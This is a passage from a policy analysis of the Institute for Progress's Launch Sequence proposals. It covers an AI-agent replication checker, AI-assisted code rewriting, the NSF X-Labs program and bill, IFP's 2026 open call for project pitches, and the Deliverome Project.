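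Brodeur and Barbarioli want to check the computational part of each paper when its author submits it to a journal. One AI agent would extract the results, and another would run the author's code to see whether it reproduces them. A third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would test whether the main results survive reasonable changes to the analysis. Each part of the analysis would receive a green, amber or red badge. A report would go to the editor and author, and readers would see it if the journal published the paper.

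The NSF would pay $3 million a year for a three-year pilot, and the federal Chief Technology Officer would supply $1 million in cloud computing credits. The pilot could be run by an institution "with experience with large-scale replication", a description that fits Brodeur's own Institute for Replication. Fifty journals would take part in the first year and 250 by the second. By the third, the system would have checked 15,000 papers, equal to half of one percent of a single year's output, at about $670 each.

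The proposal contains little direct evidence that the system would work. It describes what language models can do in general, including reading papers and writing code in dozens of languages, but reports no trial of the four agents together and no error rate. Mistakes could do real damage, because one of two planned public maps would show groups of collaborators whose work seems unusually fragile, and researchers would have no way to appeal if the system wrongly marked them down. The technical appendix also omits the agent that would vary the analysis, arguably the one that needs the most judgement.

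A larger difficulty is that the remedy addresses only part of the problem. Rerunning an author's code on the same data can catch spreadsheet errors, such as the ones Brodeur and Barbarioli mention in the debate over government debt, but it can't show whether a psychological effect appears in a new group of people or whether a laboratory result holds up in another laboratory. Much of the waste they describe comes from results that don't hold up in these ways. A green badge would be useful, but readers could easily take it to mean more than it does.

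The system also needs the code and data. Brodeur's institute began with journals that have policies on making them available (Brodeur 2024, *Institute for Replication*). Expanding from those journals to "all quantitative research" is the weakest step, because many authors can't or won't share their material. Some analyses are also too big for the cloud credits, which come to about $67 a paper. That is plenty for a typical economics study but not for a large climate simulation.

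Brodeur and Barbarioli expect federal agencies to overcome some of the reluctance. In the body of the proposal, agencies would accept badges in grant reports from the second year and require them from the third, before the pilot had finished. The closing list of recommended actions includes acceptance but not the requirement. The omission is odd, because a requirement would be far more powerful and far more likely to meet resistance.

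### The two projects in late 2026

The case for *The Great Refactor* has changed most. According to a daily.dev summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, AI could reliably translate programs of up to about 5,000 lines, with human oversight. By late 2026, engineers were using AI agents to rewrite programs of hundreds of thousands of lines in days or months, including into Rust. The testing company Curtail now considers it harder to prove that the new version behaves identically than to rewrite the program. Curtail sells a product for proving this, but Bradley and Sastry identified the same bottleneck in 2025.

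The claim that AI translation of large programs would not happen by default is no longer convincing, because companies have a clear reason to translate software they own. The argument holds up better for a small library that thousands of firms use and none controls. Somebody may now be able to translate such a library over a weekend, but it also has to be tested thoroughly and maintained for years, and others have to be persuaded to trust it. Most of the proposed budget already pays for people, including those who would do this work. The project therefore still needs money from outside the market, but its sponsors should justify the spending by the number of libraries tested and adopted rather than lines translated.

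Better AI has made the work more urgent. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them if defenders keep relying on human-speed methods. This supports quick patching at least as much as rewriting, and *Operation Patchlight* may be the better plan for the next year or two. Rewriting is slower but gives more lasting protection because it removes a whole class of errors. An organisation that started in 2027 could be fully set up by the 2030 deadline, but a five-year program would not be finished.

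The commercial argument for *The Replication Engine* has weakened in a similar way. General-purpose agents can already run an author's code and compare the output with a paper, so a journal no longer has to wait for the NSF to build the tool. Researchers are also building their own tools. *Replication reflections*, a set of slides from 2026, introduces one and lists adoption as "the hard part". Publishers still have little reason to supply a common standard, public reports across all journals or access to the underlying data, all of which require agreement more than software.

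The pilot could finish by 2030 if it began soon, but the wider rollout would continue until the tenth year, so the project qualifies only as something "set up" by then. Its link to AI is also the weaker of the two. Brodeur and Barbarioli argue mainly that AI makes checking affordable. They could have argued that it also makes checking more necessary, since researchers who use AI to produce more analyses give reviewers more to check.

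IFP has since taken a more selective view of replication in general. In a later analysis, it estimated that a well-run program could productively spend about 1.4% of the NIH budget on replication if it concentrated on recent, influential studies. A badly targeted program could waste money that would have paid for new research. Checking everything is easier to justify when it means re-running code, which is much cheaper than repeating experiments, but by the same reasoning it may still make sense to start with the papers that matter most.

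### The web page, the downloads and the endorsements

IFP presented the collection on a single web page, with the foreword first and the proposals below it. Each entry shows a title, a subtitle and a date, but no author. IFP later renamed the page's headings from "AI for Science" and "AI for Security" to "Accelerating Science" and "Strengthening Security". It also added a line to the top of *The Great Refactor* (2025) and several other proposals, saying that the projects need people to build them.

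Readers can also download proposals as separate documents, which do name the authors on the cover. In this form, *The Great Refactor* is thirteen pages long and *The Replication Engine* is eleven. A congressional aide could share one without the rest of the collection, but the copy would not include later corrections made on the website.

Between the science and security proposals, IFP placed fourteen statements under the heading "Calls to Discovery". Three come from people in government, including Senator Heinrich, three from company executives and eight from people at think tanks and other nonprofits. The contributors' organizations range from Microsoft and Google DeepMind to the conservative think tank American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

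The statements commit their signers to very little, and none promises money, staff or a vote. IFP describes them as being about "the importance of launching ambitious AI projects", and nine of the fourteen don't mention the collection. Gerry Petrella of Microsoft calls the collection "The Launch Project". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation comes closest to backing particular proposals, mentioning automated materials labs and patching software. IFP doesn't say whether the signers had read the proposals.

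The two agency officials could matter most, because their agencies might pay for some of the projects. Kathleen Fisher, who ran DARPA's information office, calls for much faster research on AI guardrails but names no project. X-Labs would use the flexible contracting powers of the NSF directorate that Erwin Gianchandani leads. He praises the collection's "optimism and possibility" but does not mention X-Labs.

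## How the invited collection became an open call

In its open call of 23 January 2026, IFP wrote that it had bound the 2025 proposals into a book and was sending copies to all 535 congressional offices.

IFP also listed the proposals' results so far. It credited Watney's X-Labs with inspiring a billion-dollar National Science Foundation program and a bipartisan bill. It said a new philanthropic fund would buy the drug-approval files that Teslo wanted to collect. Bradley had won grants to explore founding a nonprofit for *The Great Refactor*, and a bill based on *The Replication Engine* was in preparation. Government records confirm that the NSF program and the X-Labs bill exist, but IFP is the only source for the other results.

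### The NSF program

NSF first asked for comments on the program in December 2025, under the name Tech Labs. The following month, the Institute for Progress put the program's budget at up to $1 billion over five years, or up to $200 million a year. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for the program, by then renamed X-Labs. That lowered the yearly average to $150 million, which would support three to fifteen labs at a time at $10 million to $50 million a year each. Watney had originally asked for 20 labs across three agencies.

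NSF will pay the money in stages, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, due to start in December 2026. Those that pass a review get the full yearly amount for two to three years, and can then compete for a second period on the same terms. NSF had not released the criteria for the first review when it held its webinar on 30 June.

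NSF began with scientific instruments and quantum systems, then added three more topics, including AI for physical systems, on 16 September. In late November, the program's NSF page listed no awards, and the introductory webinar for the last topic was scheduled for 13 January 2027.

Some evidence supports IFP's claim of influence. The program's name and yearly amounts match those Watney proposed, and NSF runs it through the directorate and the flexible contracts he recommended. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads that directorate, had supplied a statement for the collection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* says that "sharp policy thinking" from Watney nudged the program along. The federation is a sympathetic source, though, since its chief executive also endorsed the collection.

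The same article gives more weight to two older developments. Congress created the directorate in the CHIPS and Science Act and gave it freedom to fund research in new ways, and philanthropists then spent years testing independent labs. The Good Science Project, which works to reform research funding, also counts Watney's piece as one of many precursors. The White House had already included independent labs in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to an interview by the Federation of American Scientists. NSF credits think tanks and other experts in general terms, without naming IFP.

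Even Watney's share of the credit may not belong to The Launch Sequence. His earlier X-Labs proposal, written for a different collection, was online by May 2025, three months before the launch. It already set out the yearly amounts and specified which directorate and contracts NSF should use. IFP can reasonably claim to have influenced the program, but it is much harder to show that the 2025 collection did.

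NSF also left out a central part of Watney's idea, seven years of flexible money for most labs. It instead pays for milestones within topics it chooses. The result is closest to one of the four award types in his earlier proposal, the one for teams removing a clearly defined bottleneck.

Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told *Physics World* that the X-Labs program is a "terrible idea", amid concern that it comes at the expense of basic research. According to the federation's article, the directorate is using its own budget and taking nothing from the rest of NSF. That addresses the charge of diverting money, but Congress could still have given the same sum to basic research. The administration still supports the program. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age*, published in July 2026, calls on funding agencies to support "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations".

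### The bills, the fund and the grants

Watney's influence is easier to see in the X-Labs bill. U.S. Representatives Josh Harder, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act* on 10 December 2025. It would set up a program at the National Institutes of Health, separate from the one at NSF. Its four kinds of award, XL01 to XL04, correspond to Watney's X01 to X04 in order and purpose. The main awards last seven years, and the bill limits how many labs can renew, as Watney had proposed.

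The drafters lowered the minimum award to $5 million a year and left the renewal limit to the agency's director, whereas Watney had set it at 70%. *Harder Unveils Landmark Legislation to Supercharge Medical Breakthroughs at Top Science Agency* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Harder, still gives Watney's range of $10–50 million and carries IFP's endorsement. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act of 2025* (2025), still recorded no action on the bill beyond its introduction.

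The fund for drug files would buy Common Technical Documents, the standard set of papers that a company submits to get a drug approved. IFP dated the announcement 22 January 2026, the day before the open call. Its newsletter listed the fund as a topic at a February event with the Foundation for American Innovation and 1Day Sooner. 1Day Sooner's *What Do We Mean By Clinical Trial Abundance (CTA)?* proposes legislation under which the Food and Drug Administration would disclose these files. IFP has not said who provided the money, how much there is or whether the fund has bought anything.

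IFP was one of Bradley's funders, so it should know that the grants exist. But it didn't disclose the amounts, and funding to explore founding a nonprofit falls far short of the $100 million in the proposal. IFP also didn't name the replication bill's sponsor or give its bill number, so outsiders can't trace it.

### Why IFP changed the process

IFP said it opened the call because much more money had become available. The OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was moving most of its giving to AI projects against disease, and the White House had launched the Genesis Mission, a national program for AI-driven science. IFP wrote that philanthropies and officials, which it did not name, were asking it where the money should go. The size of the OpenAI Foundation's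 commitment gives little indication of how much it will spend in any one year.

Because of its new funders, IFP now wanted projects that could go ahead on philanthropic money alone, as well as proposals for the government. A foundation can pay for a project without a new law or a change in agency rules, but it needs a plan it can check and someone to carry it out. A short list of invited authors was unlikely to supply enough plans or enough people to carry them out.

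Burga co-wrote the call. Another co-author was an intern on the emerging-technology team, according to IFP's *Jay Kim*. They consulted Gaurav Sett, a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy who had just become a non-resident fellow at IFP.

### From pitch to project plan

The call has no deadline, though IFP promised to give priority to early entries. The process runs as follows:

1. An applicant sends a pitch of 200 to 400 words. It should explain why the problem matters, if possible in lives or dollars, why the market will not solve it soon enough, and what exactly to build.
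2. IFP looks into the subject and consults its advisers and other experts. It aims to answer within a few weeks.
3. If it likes the pitch, IFP invites the applicant to write a more detailed outline.
4. If the outline is promising, IFP helps the author turn it into a project plan of less than 2,000 words, with research and editing support and comments from outside experts.
5. IFP publishes the plan as part of The Launch Sequence.
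6. IFP introduces the author to funders, policymakers and possible co-founders, and helps to find a leader if the project needs one.

IFP expects to publish each plan 8 to 14 weeks after accepting the pitch. It gives no estimate of how long a project will then wait for funding.

IFP pays authors $10,000 when it publishes their plan. People who have an idea but no time to develop it can enter as "idea scouts". A scout earns $1,000 if IFP first heard of the idea from them, they chose the ideas-only option on the form, and IFP later published a plan based on their pitch. IFP pays only one scout per plan. It also pays $1,000 to anyone who refers a successful author, provided the author names them on the application. IFP has since added a talent database for people who want to found or join a project but have no idea of their own.

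IFP claims no rights over the ideas and no share in any company that results from them. This waiver covers only IFP, and publishing a plan reveals it to everyone else, so an applicant who hopes for a patent should get advice first.

The advisory panel has five members:

- Tom Kalil, chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy and a former White House science official
- Matt Clifford, co-founder of Entrepreneurs First and founding chair of the British research funding agency ARIA
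- Kathleen Fisher, who endorsed the 2025 collection while at DARPA and now runs ARIA
- Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI
- George Church, a Harvard geneticist who has co-founded dozens of biotech companies.

IFP does not say whether the panel votes on pitches or only comments on them.

| | 2025 collection | 2026 open call |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Invitation | A pitch from anyone |
| Main audience | US government | Philanthropic funders and policymakers |
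| Length | About 2,000–3,500 words in seven proposals | Under 2,000 words |
| Pay | None announced | $10,000 for authors, $1,000 for scouts and referrers |
| Vetting | IFP's editors and reviewers, with few details published | IFP's staff, advisory panel and outside experts |
| Subject areas | Science and security | Science, security and adapting institutions |
| Intended result | Proposals for the government to take up | Plans ready to fund, preferably with a leader |

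"Adapting institutions" covers ways to help government and society cope with rapid change. IFP's examples include digital credentials that prove a user is human without revealing who they are, and tools for simulating a policy's effects before adopting it. It is also looking for ways to preserve ordinary people's influence if employers no longer need their work. IFP says it doesn't know what the best proposals for this would be, so it asks applicants for an especially strong argument that nobody else will act.

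The call drops one of the 2025 conditions, that a project could be achieved or set up by 2030. This allows slower projects but removes the only deadline IFP had set. The other two remain but are looser. A project must address a market failure or a gap in policy, and advanced AI must be a key part of the problem or the solution. IFP reads the AI condition broadly enough to include better protective masks, because AI may make engineered viruses easier to produce.

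### The Deliverome Project

IFP published the first new plan, *The Deliverome Project*, on 27 May 2026. It concerns medicines that need to reach particular cells, such as gene editors and some cancer drugs. AI is speeding up the design of these medicines, but many collect in the liver instead of reaching the right tissue. To steer a drug elsewhere, researchers need a protein on the surface of the target cells that is rare on other cells and quickly pulls the drug inside.

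The discovery of RNA interference won a Nobel Prize in 2006, but for years drugs that used it to switch off genes worked in a dish and failed in the body. They succeeded once scientists found a suitable protein on liver cells, and nearly all the approved ones still treat liver diseases.

The project would measure surface proteins across healthy human tissues and some diseased ones, test how well they take in cargo, and publish the results for anyone to use. Its goal is to increase the number of usable targets tenfold in five years. The first phase would take two years, 12 people and $10 million to develop the methods. The second would take three years, more than 20 people and more than $25 million to apply them at scale.

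The market failure argument is among the more convincing ones in The Launch Sequence. A drug company that pays to find a new target may see a competitor use it to make a slightly better drug. Startup investors want a product they can protect, and universities reward new findings more than the slow work of building a database. The Launch Sequence also cites the economist Matteo Tranchero, who found that public data linking genes to diseases increased private investment in the targets the data revealed. But about a third of that investment went to false leads, so the project's value depends heavily on the quality of its measurements.

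The plan keeps the 2025 headings and adds a call for partners, with a list of the tissue samples and expertise the project needs. It looks like the model IFP had in mind in January. It would cost just over $35 million, about a tenth as much as the peptide database, and unlike the database, it would not depend on a federal agency. It also has people to run it. According to IFP, Bobby Hollingsworth and Becca J. Carlson, two of the plan's authors, are the co-founders and co-chief executives of Deliverome Bio, the nonprofit that will do the work. They announced its launch in the plan, with Anthropic among the early collaborators and seed funding from Radial, a program at the Astera Institute, but did not say how much funding it received.

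The plan is weaker evidence that the open call works. It appeared about 18 weeks after the call, long enough for the full process, but IFP doesn't say whether it began as a pitch from strangers or whether IFP found the funder. Astera already knew the collection, because its head of strategic investments, Eli Dourado, had supplied a statement in 2025.

The figures could also have used another check. According to the plan, more than 80% of one class of cancer drugs in development target the same 11 proteins, fewer than 0.5% of those available. The Deliverome Project's own website instead gives 11 as the number of proteins targeted by approved drugs, and puts the share explored below 0.4%. Eleven of the roughly 2,300 proteins it counts is nearly 0.5%. These differences don't affect the argument, but a funder might well ask about them.

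In September 2026, eight months after the call opened, this was still the only plan IFP had added to the collection. IFP has not published the number of pitches it received, so the low output could reflect weak entries, strict vetting or a shortage of staff time. IFP may also be preparing several more plans.

### Where the open call could go wrong

IFP guards against funding what the market would supply anyway mainly by considering only projects that address a market failure or policy gap. Applicants have to make that case in a few hundred words, and it can go out of date quickly, as part of the case for *The Great Refactor* did. IFP has not announced any plan to review the case again after publication, when a funder may be about to rely on it.

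Short pitches and cash rewards may also attract many entries written by AI. IFP knows about this risk, because its list of wanted projects includes funding methods that can withstand mass-produced applications. IFP doesn't describe a defence of this kind for its own call, although the outline stage should stop many weak entries.

Disputes over who had an idea first are likely in an open process, and IFP has decided in advance that it will settle them itself. It has not published an appeal process or promised to keep a dated record of pitches. Its long list of example projects makes the problem worse, since a scout who proposes something close to an item on the list may learn that IFP had already thought of it. Credit for an idea can matter more to an applicant than the $1,000 reward. The call does not promise confidentiality, and IFP tells applicants that it will discuss pitches with advisers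 and experts.

A plan can also go unused because nobody is available to build it. IFP prefers applicants who would lead their own projects, and it offers the others help with recruitment and the talent database. These measures are sensible, but IFP will still publish a plan that has no leader. Authors receive the whole honorarium on publication, so the payment gives them no further reason to help find one.

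The most serious gap is that the open call has no rule on advisers disclosing their interests or stepping aside. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, and the OpenAI Foundation is the first funder IFP names in the call. Kalil runs a philanthropic organisation, Fisher runs a public funding agency, and Clifford and Church have built their careers on starting companies. Any of them might have an interest in a project they assess. IFP refuses corporate donations, but that policy covers gifts to the institute, not its advisers' outside interests.

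IFP has a similar tie. According to IFP's *Caleb Watney*, Watney stepped down as co-chief executive in 2026 and now directs public policy at Coefficient Giving, an IFP funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, while remaining on IFP's board. Such connections are useful for a project that exists partly to introduce people to funders, and banning them would defeat that purpose. IFP could instead state beside each plan which advisers and board members have a stake in it or work for a possible funder. *The Deliverome Project* names its seed funder and early collaborators but includes no such statement.
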